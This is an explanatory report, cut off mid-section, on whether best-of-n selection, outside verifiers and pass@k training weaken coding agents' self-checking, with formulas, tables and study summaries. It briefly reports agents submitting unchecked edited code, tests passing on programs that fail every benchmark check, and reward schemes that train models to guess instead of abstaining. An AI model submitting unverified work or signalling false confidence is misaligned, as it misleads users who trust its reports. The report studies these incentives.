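# External verifiers, best-of-n selection and pass@k training as substitutes for an agent's own checking

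## Self-checks, outside verifiers, best-of-n and pass@k

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to work on software. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and decides when to stop. If a user asks it to fix a bug, the agent could write a fix, test it, correct any problems the test reveals and hand over one result. Or it could write eight fixes without testing any of them, and rely on a later run of the project's test suite to find one that works.

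Commercial tools already offer something close to the eight-fix arrangement. Cursor's *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*, the release notes for version 2.0 of its code editor, announced that users could run up to eight agents in parallel on a single prompt, each in its own copy of the code. A reply in *What’s the point of multiple agents?*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, explains that several models work on the same task and the user compares the results and applies the best one, so a person chooses instead of a test suite.

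The eight-fix arrangement could make the agent's own testing less valuable, because a good sorter finds a working fix anyway. It could also make testing less common, if developers train agents to succeed once in eight tries and so put less pressure on each try.

An attempt is one complete answer or piece of work that a model produces for a task. A self-check is any step in which the model tests or reviews its own attempt before submitting it. An outside verifier is anything else that evaluates an attempt, such as a test suite, a proof checker, an answer key, a separate model or a person. A self-check can use an outside verifier, as when an agent runs a test suite that someone else wrote.

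### Three jobs of a self-check

A self-check can serve three purposes. It can expose an error for the agent to repair, help the agent choose which of several versions to submit, and give the user a reason to trust or distrust the result, as when an agent reports that one test still fails. The extreme case of the third purpose is abstaining, where the agent declines to submit or says that the result may be wrong.

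Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured repair and trust separately in ten command-line agents. They identified the point in each run when the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the machine's state at that point, and ran the benchmark's official grader on it. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between that first solution and the final submission. This suggests that repair helps considerably, but some of the gain may not be due to checking, because the figure covers everything the agents did after the first solution, and the study had no comparison group of agents that submitted their first solution immediately. The agents' checks caught only 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents then fixed only 49% of the errors they had caught.

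The same agents did worse on trust. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but when it found none, the solution was right only 52% of the time. A clean result from the agent's own check was therefore weak evidence that a solution was correct, because many solutions were wrong and the checks missed nearly four in ten of those.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines agents that write physical simulation programs. One agent's tests all passed, but the program it submitted failed all six of the benchmark's checks. In 15 cases, 6% of the failed submissions, the agent changed its program after testing it and submitted the new version without checking it again.

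Best-of-n means producing n attempts and delivering the one that a verifier accepts or scores highest. Of the three jobs, it directly replaces only the choice of which attempt to submit. It does not repair attempts, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that evaluation cannot recover a good solution that is absent from the candidates. Extra attempts may make repair less necessary, since one of the eight fixes may already be correct, but if all eight contain the same mistake, the test suite can only reject them.

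If the project's test suite is thorough and the user sees the result, a pass is a good reason to trust the fix. That assurance comes from the quality of the tests, not from selection itself. A verifier that only ranks the eight fixes will put one first even if none of them works, so the user learns only that it ranked higher than the other seven.

### Measuring one attempt and many

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, so pass@1 is single-attempt accuracy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 hand-written programming problems. An attempt counted as correct if it passed the problem's unit tests, which are small automatic tests of what code does.

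If every attempt at a task has the same chance p of being correct, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that fixes a certain bug one time in five has a pass@1 of 20% on that bug and a pass@8 of 1 − 0.8^8, or about 83%.

A benchmark score is an average over tasks, so the pass@k formula has to be applied to each task before averaging. Suppose an agent solves one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 50%. Applying the formula to that average gives a pass@8 of 99.6%, but the true average is about 78%. With eight attempts, the agent almost always solves the easy task but solves the hard one only 57% of the time.

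Real agents show the same pattern. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran a small OpenAI model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. One attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and eight attempts included a correct fix for 79.0%. If every bug had been equally hard and every attempt independent, eight attempts would have solved practically all of them.

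In practice researchers do not know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a sample of attempts. Chen and colleagues showed that the obvious method, putting the sample's success rate into the formula as p, gives a biased estimate that is too low on average. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

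Their alternative is to draw n attempts, where n is at least k, count the number c that are correct, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that contain no correct attempt. Suppose that an agent makes four attempts and one is correct, and we want pass@2. Four attempts form six pairs. Three of those pairs include the correct attempt, so the estimate is 50%. The biased method would put 25% into the formula and get about 44%.

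*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a short proof that the estimator is unbiased. Any group of k attempts picked at random from the n is a fair sample of k attempts, so averaging over all such groups leaves the expected value unchanged. The paper also proves that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k.

Greater diversity among a model's attempts at the same task raises pass@k. Chen and colleagues adjusted diversity through temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. More varied attempts are individually less likely to succeed, but a large set of them is more likely to include a success. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

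### Why pass@k is a ceiling

A user who runs eight agents wants the one fix that works. The accuracy of the delivered fix is pass@k, the probability that at least one of the k attempts is correct, multiplied by the probability that the verifier picks a correct attempt when one exists. A perfect verifier, which accepts every correct attempt and no wrong one, makes the second probability 1, so delivered accuracy equals pass@k. With any weaker verifier, delivered accuracy is below pass@k.

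Unit tests can be much better than a model's own confidence at selecting a correct attempt. Chen and colleagues drew 100 attempts per problem from their best model. When unit tests chose among them, the result was correct on 77.5% of problems, compared with 44.5% when they chose the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token. A single attempt scored 37.7%, so selection by tests added about 40 percentage points and selection by the model's probabilities added about 7. However, the same tests both selected and graded the attempts, which made them a perfect verifier by construction, and nobody fixing a bug in a live project has one.

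Sunkaraneni and colleagues got much closer to the ceiling without access to the grading tests. Their selector, built from models that criticise and compare the candidate fixes, picked a correct one on 76.4% of tasks, where a perfect choice would have given 79.0%. That is 78% of the available gain over a single attempt. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports both ends of this range, with 16 attempts per bug. Choosing at random solved 22.6% of the bugs for one model and 39.6% for another, while choosing with the grading tests solved 51.4% and 65.6%. Real verifiers fall between these limits, and they score lower when they accept wrong attempts (false positives).

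The Qwen team at Alibaba argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that a perfect verifier "is not a realistic target" for coding agents, because tests and scoring guides only approximate what a person wanted. Proof checkers and answer keys come closer for problems that have a formal statement or a known answer.

Both pass@1 and pass@k matter. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability for a user who gets one answer, and pass@k as a measure of what the model can reach in repeated attempts. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, write that deployed systems still depend on pass@1 because time and cost are limited, verifiers do not cover every request, and systems need a fallback.

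Neither number measures carefulness, meaning how often and how accurately a model checks an attempt before submitting it. Two agents can have the same pass@1, one because it writes good first drafts and the other because it catches its mistakes. Even how often agents check is hard to measure. Luo and colleagues found that agents ran some check after completing a first solution in 99.5% of cases. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead looked at each round of editing, and found that agents ran a check before the next edit or the end of the run only 6% to 14% of the time. The studies used different agents and tasks, but their findings are compatible, because an agent can go through many rounds of editing without testing and then test at the end.

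### Training with outcome rewards

Developers of coding agents rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes a group of attempts at a task, a verifier scores each one, and training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Under an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final result passes the verifier's check. The coding-agent stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses an outcome reward. When the agent stops, the system runs the task's tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise, without separately scoring the agent's intermediate steps.

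"Better" here means better than the rest of the group. The common method set out in *Checking the Checkers* (2026) subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides the difference by the spread of scores in the group. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the difference is +0.75 for each passing attempt and −0.25 for each failing one. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate that this happens to 43% of groups of eight when each attempt has a 10% chance of passing. They avoid much of this waste by giving partial credit: an attempt that meets 3 of 12 requirements scores 0.25, unless it breaks something that worked before, in which case it scores 0.

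A self-check therefore receives no direct reward. But the adjustment applies to the whole attempt, so if attempts with a useful test pass more often than those without one, training makes testing more likely, along with everything else in those attempts.

Pass@k training rewards a group of k attempts if any one of them is correct, so a wrong attempt does not lower the score of a group that also contains a right one. This is why it might weaken self-checking.

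### Where the outside verifier stands

"The agent had a verifier" can describe three quite different setups, and much of the evidence on self-checking depends on which one a study used.

An external verifier may be used only in training. Mehta and colleagues trained their agent on 1,700 tasks whose grading tests it never saw. The agent received a specification, did the work, and got a score at the end. While working, it had to produce its own evidence that the result was correct, as it must after training, when there are no graders. A verifier used this way does not replace any of the agent's own checking, and may well encourage it.

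The verifier may instead run within the agent's working loop, early enough for the agent to act on its verdicts. OpenAI (2025) described codex-1, the model behind its Codex coding agent, as trained to run tests repeatedly until they pass. When the user's project supplies those tests, they do much of the work of finding errors, but the agent still has to fix them. Zhang and colleagues compare four ways of building checks into this loop: instructions at the start, reminders during the work, a gate that sends the agent back to check when it tries to finish, and a separate model that reviews the work before acceptance. The first three get the agent to check itself, and only the separate reviewer is an outside verifier. The reviewer can run its own tests but cannot change the work, so the agent has to fix any problems it reports.

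The verifier may instead select among finished attempts. This is the eight-fix arrangement, which Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested. The agent never receives the verdict, so it cannot use it to repair its work.

A verifier can also play one role during training and a different one, or none, when the model is in use. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a training loop in which a separate verifier criticised each answer, the model revised it, and the reward depended only on the final answer. The model's first answers improved, even when the researchers removed the verifier, although it could have learned to submit careless ones and wait for the criticism.

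## Theory: the worth of a self-check when a perfect verifier picks the winner

When a perfect verifier chooses among eight fixes, a bug in one of them does no harm as long as another is correct. So a self-check on any one fix is worth less than it would be if the agent had produced only that fix, and we can calculate the difference with basic probability.

Suppose that a self-check, together with any repair it leads to, raises an attempt's chance of success from p to p + d, that attempts succeed or fail independently, and that compute is the only resource that attempts and self-checks use. The calculations of what self-checks are worth are this report's own, not published results.

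### Checking one attempt or all of them

Take first an agent that checks only one of its k attempts. The other k − 1 attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^(k−1). If any of them succeeds, the verifier finds it and the check makes no difference. If they all fail, everything depends on the checked attempt, and the check has raised its chance by d. The gain in pass@k is therefore

d(1 − p)^(k−1)

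With a single attempt the gain is d, and each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. If p is 40% and a check adds 10 percentage points, the gain is 10 points with one attempt, 3.6 with three and 0.28 with eight.

Extra attempts lose value in the same way. One more attempt matters only if the first k all fail, so it is worth p(1 − p)^k. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) derives the best way to divide a fixed number of attempts among tasks when the pass rates are known in advance and no verifier reports which tasks are already solved. Tasks of intermediate difficulty get the most attempts, and the hardest get none because another attempt would almost certainly fail. A check with a fixed d, by contrast, is worth most on the hardest tasks. In practice d probably shrinks on those tasks, since an agent that rarely solves a problem often cannot repair its own failures.

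If the agent checks all k attempts, the chance that every one fails drops from (1 − p)^k to (1 − p − d)^k. For small d, the gain is about

k(1 − p)^(k−1) × d

or k times the gain from one check. The approximation is a little too high, because each check makes the others less likely to matter. The table below uses exact figures for eight attempts at a moderate task and a hard one.

| | Moderate task | Hard task |
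|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without a check | 40% | 2% |
| Chance of success with a check | 50% | 3% |
| Gain in pass@1 | 10 points | 1 point |
| Pass@8, no attempts checked | 98.3% | 14.9% |
| Pass@8, all eight checked | 99.6% | 21.6% |
| Gain in pass@8 from eight checks | 1.3 points | 6.7 points |
| Gain in pass@8 from one check | 0.28 points | 0.87 points |

On the moderate task, self-checks add little when a perfect verifier picks from eight attempts. On the hard task, checking becomes more valuable in total, because all eight attempts usually fail and each check is another chance to correct one.

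For small d, the total gain in pass@k exceeds the gain in pass@1 when k(1 − p)^(k−1) is greater than 1. With eight attempts, that means p below roughly 0.26. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) plots the same boundary for a training method. The boundary falls as the number of attempts grows, from 0.50 for two attempts to 0.37 for four and 0.17 for sixteen.

But the agent has to run eight checks to get that total. Per check, the gain is 0.16 points on the moderate task and 0.84 points on the hard one, compared with 10 points and 1 point when there is only one attempt. The gain per check falls as the number of attempts grows, unless p is zero.

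A small change in percentage points can also mean a large change in the number of failures. On the moderate task, checking all eight attempts cuts the failure rate from 1.7% to 0.4%, removing about three quarters of the remaining failures. With only one attempt, checking removes only a sixth of failures. If each failure is very serious, the last 1.3 points may justify the extra checking.

The gain from checking, like pass@k itself, has to be calculated separately for each task. In the earlier pair of tasks, with success rates of 90% and 10%, a check that adds 5 points to each raises average pass@1 by 5 points. It raises average pass@8 by 7.9 points, almost all of it from the hard task. Putting the average success rate of 50% into the formula would give a gain of only 0.2 points. So a high average score is not enough to show that self-checks have become worthless.

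Pass@k is also a poor measure of what self-checks do on easier tasks. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that pass@k is a weighted average, over all probability levels p, of the share of tasks that a model solves with probability at least p. The weight at level p is k(1 − p)^(k−1), the same factor as in the gain from checking. When k is very large, pass@k measures only the share of tasks that the model has any chance of solving. An agent whose self-checks raised its success rate from 50% to 90% on every task would gain 40 points of pass@1 but only 0.4 points of pass@8.

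### Checks against extra attempts at equal compute

So far we have assumed that checks use none of the agent's budget. When the budget is fixed, an agent that checks its work can make fewer attempts, so the fair comparison is between checking and making more attempts.

Let an unchecked attempt cost 1 unit of compute and a check cost f units. A budget of B units pays for B unchecked attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^B. The same budget pays for B/(1 + f) checked attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p − d)^(B/(1+f)). Checking is better if the second probability is lower, and this simplifies to

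1 − p − d < (1 − p)^(1+f)

The left side is the chance that one checked attempt fails, and the right side is the chance that unchecked attempts using the same total compute all fail. Neither side depends on the budget B, so checking is either a better use of compute at every budget or a worse one at every budget, apart from rounding to whole attempts.

When p is 0.4 and a check uses half as much compute as an attempt, d must exceed about 0.135 for the check to be worthwhile. The check in the moderate case adds only 0.10, so extra attempts are a better use of the compute. Twelve units of compute allow eight checked attempts, with a 99.6% chance of at least one success, or twelve unchecked attempts, with a 99.8% chance. In the hard case, the chances are nearly equal, at 21.6% with checks and 21.5% without.

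The next table gives the smallest gain that justifies a check, in percentage points.

| Chance of success without a check | Check costs 5% of an attempt | Check costs 50% | Check costs 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 13.5 | 24.0 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 11.1 | 16.0 |

Quick checks remain worthwhile even with a perfect verifier. If a test uses 5% as much compute as an attempt, it only has to raise a 40% success rate by 1.5 points to be worth running. A longer review has to raise it by much more.

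Figures from Luo and colleagues' command-line agents give a rough idea of whether real checks reach these levels. Those agents caught and fixed about 30% of their failures. If that share held for every task, and checks never damaged a correct solution, checking would beat extra sampling on a task the agent solves 40% of the time, as long as the check used less than about 0.70 of the budget for one attempt. On a task it solves 80% of the time, the limit would be about 0.22. The 30% share is surely too generous for the hardest tasks, where agents are likely to repair far fewer of their failures.

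Without a verifier, the self-check goes from a poor use of compute to the better choice. Twelve unchecked attempts at the moderate task almost certainly include a correct one, but a user who cannot tell which it is and picks at random gets a correct result only 40% of the time, the same as with a single unchecked attempt. One checked attempt is correct 50% of the time.

There is an exception when answers are easy to compare, because a system can then take a majority vote (self-consistency) without knowing which answer is correct. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared repeated sampling with two self-review methods, using the same number of tokens for each and revealing correct answers to none. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its own output, and Reflexion adds a memory of past failures. Repeated sampling did better than both in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.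 Voting works well for numerical answers, but eight fixes for a software bug may all be written differently, and a simple vote cannot choose among them.

### When a check does more than another attempt would

A self-check uses compute inside an attempt that could instead go to more attempts. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) analyses a similar choice between a few long attempts and many short ones in mathematical reasoning. It divides each attempt into equal blocks of reasoning. In every block the model has the same chance of finding a workable strategy, and it may then need more blocks to carry it out.

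If the model can carry out any strategy immediately and without fail, how the budget is divided doesn't affect the chance of success. For example, one attempt of twelve blocks is as likely to succeed as twelve attempts of one block. If carrying out a strategy takes time, longer attempts can be more likely to succeed, because a model that finds a strategy early has compute left to complete it.

The first situation is an exact tie in the equal-compute condition, because a self-check that amounts to another independent try is worth no more than the same amount of fresh sampling. A self-check can do better only if it uses something from the existing draft. For example, a failed test can point to one wrong line, and correcting that line is easier than writing the whole program again.

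Experiments on repair give mixed results, and they differ in what the model learns from a failure. *AlgoVeri* (2026) used formal proof checkers, which are about as close to perfect verifiers as programming offers. It compared many single attempts by GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, with fewer chains of repeated repair, some of them 15 rounds long, while holding total generation equal. Repair did not significantly outperform fresh attempts and often did worse. Google's Gemini model kept improving over the rounds, and its pass rate in Dafny, one of the proof languages, nearly tripled. But the equal-compute comparison covered only the OpenAI model, so Gemini might have done just as well with fresh attempts.

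Repair worked better with ordinary error messages. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave seven models up to five attempts at short Python problems, returning the error message after each failure. Success rates rose by 4.9 to 17.1 points on one benchmark and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on the other, with most of the improvement in the first two rounds of repair. Measured by tokens used, repair compared more favorably with fresh attempts as models became more capable.

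Arimbur also found that models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names, but only about 45% of those in which the program ran and gave the wrong output. The error message for an undefined name nearly identifies the correction, whereas with a wrong output the model has to work out the cause. The error messages came from the same tests that decided success, so gains should be smaller for agents that have to write their own tests.

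*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared eight quick attempts with one attempt made after longer reasoning on three sets of programming problems. On MBPP+, the quick attempts came within 0.2 points of the reasoned one while using less than half the time and energy. On HumanEval+, the reasoned attempt was 1.3 points more accurate and also faster. On LiveCodeBench, the quick attempts were 1.3 points more accurate and used similar resources. Longer reasoning includes much besides self-checking, so these results do not isolate d, but they suggest that neither strategy is the better use of compute on every kind of task.

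When a verifier reports after every attempt, the decision is which unsolved task to attempt next, not how many attempts to assign in advance, as *Give Up to Get More* points out. The system can stop at the first success, so checking should be judged by the average work needed to reach it. Measured in unchecked attempts, that average is 1/p without checks and (1 + f)/(p + d) with them. Checking lowers it only if d is greater than f × p. For a 40% task and a check that takes half as much work as an attempt, the required gain rises from 13.5 to 20 points. Stopping early favours quick, unchecked attempts because the system skips the remaining ones once one succeeds.

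### What pass@k training rewards

Training changes a model's parameters in the direction that raises the reward fastest. This direction is the gradient. For a single prompt, Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, derives the gradient of pass@k from the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k. A small rise in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much, so

gradient of pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × gradient of pass@1

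Because the factor is never negative, pass@k training pushes the model in the same direction as ordinary training on a given prompt, towards a higher chance of success on each attempt. Any habit that raises p, such as testing a fix before submitting it, improves both objectives.

A correct attempt always receives full reward, while a wrong one receives it whenever another attempt in its group succeeds. With eight attempts and p at 0.4, a wrong attempt receives full reward 97.2% of the time, so being correct still raises the chance of full reward, but by only 2.8 percentage points. This difference is (1 − p)^(k−1), which Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, interpret as the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail.

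The undeserved rewards can still make training inefficient. A simple version of pass@k training gives every attempt in a successful group the same positive score, so it reinforces wrong attempts that happened to accompany a correct one. Zhang, Gao and colleagues call this hitchhiking. Over many groups, correct attempts receive more reward on average than wrong ones, but any single update may be misleading. Their method gives wrong attempts no weight and multiplies the score of each correct attempt by an estimate of k(1 − p)^(k−1).

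Pass@k training pushes a model to improve less as the model becomes more reliable. For groups of eight, the factor falls from about 6.9 when p is 0.02 to 0.22 when p is 0.4, 0.06 when p is 0.5 and less than one in a million when p is 0.9. Pass@8 training therefore does almost nothing to teach an agent to catch its remaining mistakes on a task it already solves 90% of the time, although a user who receives one attempt would still see a failure one time in ten.

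In practice the pressure can disappear altogether. Thrampoulidis and colleagues consider training that draws more than k attempts and estimates pass@k from them. When fewer than k − 1 of the attempts are wrong, any group of k that includes one correct attempt must include another, so the correct attempts receive no weight. With 16 attempts and k = 8, this happens once ten are correct.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter pass@8 rule, which reinforces a correct attempt only when it is the sole success among eight and gives wrong attempts no weight. Most groups provide no training signal, because the chance of exactly one success in eight is at most 39%, which occurs when p is one in eight.

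At the other extreme, where p is close to zero, the factor approaches its maximum of k. Pass@k training should be most useful here, but the large factor helps only after the model has found a correct attempt by chance. Yu objects that training has to estimate the gradient from actual attempts, so a group with no success gives an estimate of zero, however large the factor. At a success rate of 2%, 85% of groups of eight have no success. Ordinary outcome rewards have the same weakness, so this is not a reason to prefer them on such tasks.

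Yu also proves that if a model produces one kind of correct solution with probability below ε, a group of k attempts includes it with probability at most about kε. Training meanwhile strengthens the kind of solution that the model has already found. The same could happen with careful working habits. If an agent tests its work in only 1% of attempts, a group of eight includes a tested attempt less than 8% of the time, and the other groups contain no evidence that testing helps.

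Yu concludes from these two weaknesses that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but a poor training objective. Zhang, Gao and colleagues see the fading signal as an advantage. A model's probabilities must add up to one, so making one correct solution more likely makes others less likely. If a model succeeds half the time, ten attempts all fail less than once in a thousand, so further reinforcement gains very little and uses up probability that could go to alternatives. This argument is sound if a good verifier will always select among ten attempts, but if the user will sometimes receive a single attempt, the model has stopped improving too early.

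The boundary at p = 0.26 matters less in training than in deployment. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that developers can absorb the constant k into the learning rate, which sets the size of every update. Whether the factor is above or below 1 therefore depends partly on how the updates are scaled. Changing the learning rate does not alter the relative emphasis on different prompts. With groups of eight, the weight on a prompt with a 2% success rate, relative to one with a 40% success rate, is 31 times what it is in ordinary training.

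Yu's relation holds for one prompt at a time. Barakat and colleagues show that the two objectives can conflict across prompts, because all prompts share the model's parameters.

The relation also assumes that self-checks carry no penalty. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.01 from the reward for every check, to discourage long and expensive attempts. In the moderate case, ordinary training would still favour checking, since a check raises the expected reward by 0.10. Under pass@8 training, eight checks would raise the group's expected reward by only 0.013, while the penalties would total 0.08, so training would tend to remove the checks. Pass@k training makes the benefit of checking small enough for a minor penalty to outweigh it, though it does not itself reward carelessness.

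### Abstaining under 0/1 scoring

A self-check can also lead an agent to abstain when it finds a problem it cannot fix. Under a 0/1 outcome reward, abstaining and submitting a wrong result both earn 0. Submitting has some chance of earning 1, so abstaining is never the better choice. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* for any grader that scores this way, whatever the model believes about the correct answer.

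Pass@k training still ranks guessing above abstaining. If a guess has probability g of being correct, replacing it with an abstention lowers the group's expected reward by g(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the success rate of the other attempts. With eight attempts and p at 0.4, abstaining instead of making a guess that has a 10% chance of success lowers the expected reward by 0.0028. This is smaller than the loss of 0.10 with a single attempt, but abstaining still brings no gain to offset it.

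With a perfect verifier, this incentive does no harm to the user. The verifier rejects every wrong attempt, so even an attempt that is unlikely to be right is worth submitting. But when a model trained this way works without a verifier, its wrong guesses reach the user.

Kalai and colleagues tested a self-check of this kind on 4,326 factual questions. The model answered each question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the check lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28 on a scale that subtracted one point for each wrong answer. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to about 14%. Judged by accuracy alone, the check made GPT-5 worse, because accuracy does not reflect this 30-point drop in wrong answers.

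The same pressure appears in training. *KARL* (2026) trained models to answer short factual questions. Under a 0/1 reward, abstentions fell to zero early in training while accuracy rose. Scoring wrong answers −1 and abstentions 0 did not reliably solve this, because models often learned to abstain too much, sometimes on every question.

A penalty for wrong answers does give a model a reason to abstain. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention scores 0, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being correct exceeds L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust its caution to match.

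If a developer combines such a penalty with pass@k training and sets the group's reward to the highest score among its attempts, one correct attempt cancels the penalties for all the wrong ones. One abstention guarantees the group a score of at least 0, so the agent can guess on every other attempt without risk. To keep the incentive to abstain, the developer would have to penalize each wrong attempt separately.

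### When the assumptions fail

Attempts can reasonably be assumed independent when the same model starts afresh on the same task each time, provided that p is the success rate on that task. Across a benchmark, attempts can look strongly correlated just because some tasks are much harder than others. If a bug report is misleading, the agent may misread it in all eight attempts, so p is close to zero for that task. A self-check would be valuable if it exposed the misreading, but the agent may write its tests from the same misreading, and then d is also close to zero.

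Attempts are no longer independent when later ones can use earlier failures. *ReAPO* (2026) tested this with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. One method used the whole budget on separate first attempts. The other used it on pairs of attempts: if the verifier rejected the first answer, the model tried again with that failed attempt in view. Separate attempts were slightly better at very small budgets. At large budgets the pairs were more efficient, matching the success rate of 2,048 separate attempts with about 1.7 times fewer responses. When retries learn from failure in this way, further attempts are worth more than the formulas predict, so a self-check before the first submission is worth less by comparison.

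Self-checks are worth more when the verifier is imperfect. Such a verifier can accept wrong attempts, which limits the accuracy that selection can reach, so the quality of every attempt matters, not only that of the best one. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct attempt and 20% of wrong ones, and the user receives one of the accepted attempts at random. In the moderate case with eight attempts, a self-check on every attempt raises delivered accuracy by 6.6 points, from about 77% to 83%, which is five times the gain with a perfect verifier.

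*Fewer Bits, More Tries* offers some evidence that better attempts are also easier to select. On LiveCodeBench, the visible tests sometimes selected a wrong program when a correct one was among the candidates. These errors lowered accuracy by 12.5 points when the model answered directly and by 3.4 points when it reasoned first.

Someone or something usually has to judge each attempt, so extra attempts require more than the compute to produce them. If judging an attempt takes as many resources as producing it, and a self-check takes half as many, the gain needed to justify the self-check on a 40% task falls from 13.5 to 7.2 points. The 10-point check that lost to extra sampling would then be the better choice. A self-check could be worthwhile for a developer who has to read and compare eight fixes by hand, even though the same compute could have produced four more fixes.

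## Training experiments: diversity and single-attempt accuracy under pass@k

In some experiments, pass@k training preserves single-attempt accuracy. In others, single-attempt accuracy falls by two to four percentage points while pass@k rises. This drop may be surprising, because on any one prompt, pass@k training and ordinary training both push a model towards a higher chance of success on each attempt. The full drop affects users who receive a single attempt with no external check.

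### Scoring a group of attempts

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) developed one of the main training methods, which has three versions, in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*. (This is not the Chen team that tested Codex.) All three begin like ordinary training, with the model making N attempts at a task and a verifier scoring each one 1 or 0.

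The first version divides the attempts into separate groups of k and scores each group by its best attempt. It then subtracts the average group score and divides by the spread of the group scores, as ordinary training does with the scores of single attempts. Every attempt in a group receives the result, called the advantage, which sets how strongly training makes that attempt more likely, or less likely if the advantage is negative.

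Suppose the model makes eight attempts, two of them correct, and k is 4, so there are two groups. If both correct attempts land in the same group, that group's advantage is +1 and the other's is −1, so two wrong attempts get as much reinforcement as the two correct ones. If each group has one correct attempt, both groups score 1 and the model learns nothing.

The second version draws many groups at random from the same attempts and adds up each attempt's advantages across those groups. With 32 attempts per task, this worked better than separate groups and came close to the pass@k that separate groups reached with 128 attempts.

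The third version replaces the random draws with an average over every possible group. Eight attempts form 70 groups of four. If two of the eight attempts are correct, 15 groups contain only wrong attempts and score 0, and the other 55 score 1. The average score is 0.786 and the standard deviation is 0.410. A successful group therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.786)/0.410, or +0.52, and a failed group has an advantage of −1.91.

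A correct attempt makes every group it joins successful, so its advantage is +0.52. A wrong attempt belongs to 35 groups, 25 with a correct attempt and 10 without. Its advantage is the average of +0.52 for those 25 groups and −1.91 for the other 10, which is −0.17.

Chen and colleagues derive a closed formula for this average, which simplifies to two short expressions. Let c be the number of correct attempts and R the unbiased pass@k estimate, which is the share of possible groups that contain at least one correct attempt. Then

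advantage of a correct attempt = √((1 − R)/R)

advantage of a wrong attempt = −(c/(N − c)) × √((1 − R)/R)

When k is 1, R is the success rate c/N, and the same expressions describe ordinary training. Pass@k training replaces the pass@1 in these expressions with pass@k. The next table compares the two kinds of training for eight attempts.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Ordinary training: correct | Ordinary training: wrong | Pass@4 training: correct | Pass@4 training: wrong |
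|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.52 | −0.17 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | +0.28 | −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 0 | 0 |

If five of the eight attempts are correct, only three are wrong, so every group of four includes at least one correct attempt. Every group therefore scores 1, which makes the signal zero.

The formula fixes one fault of the first version by never giving a wrong attempt a positive advantage. A self-check that turns wrong attempts into correct ones still earns reinforcement, but less than under ordinary training. When two of eight attempts are correct, the difference in advantage between a correct and a wrong attempt is 2.31 under ordinary training and 0.70 under pass@4 training. When four are correct, the difference is 2.00 under ordinary training and 0.24 under pass@4 training. When five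 are correct, pass@4 training gives no reinforcement for catching the errors in the other three.

### Gains in diversity and accuracy

Chen and colleagues first tried pass@k training on text mazes, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open Alibaba model. After ordinary training, the model had a pass@1 of 13.9% and a pass@k of 14.4%, averaged over eight maze sizes. More attempts barely helped, because the model solved a given maze almost every time or almost never.

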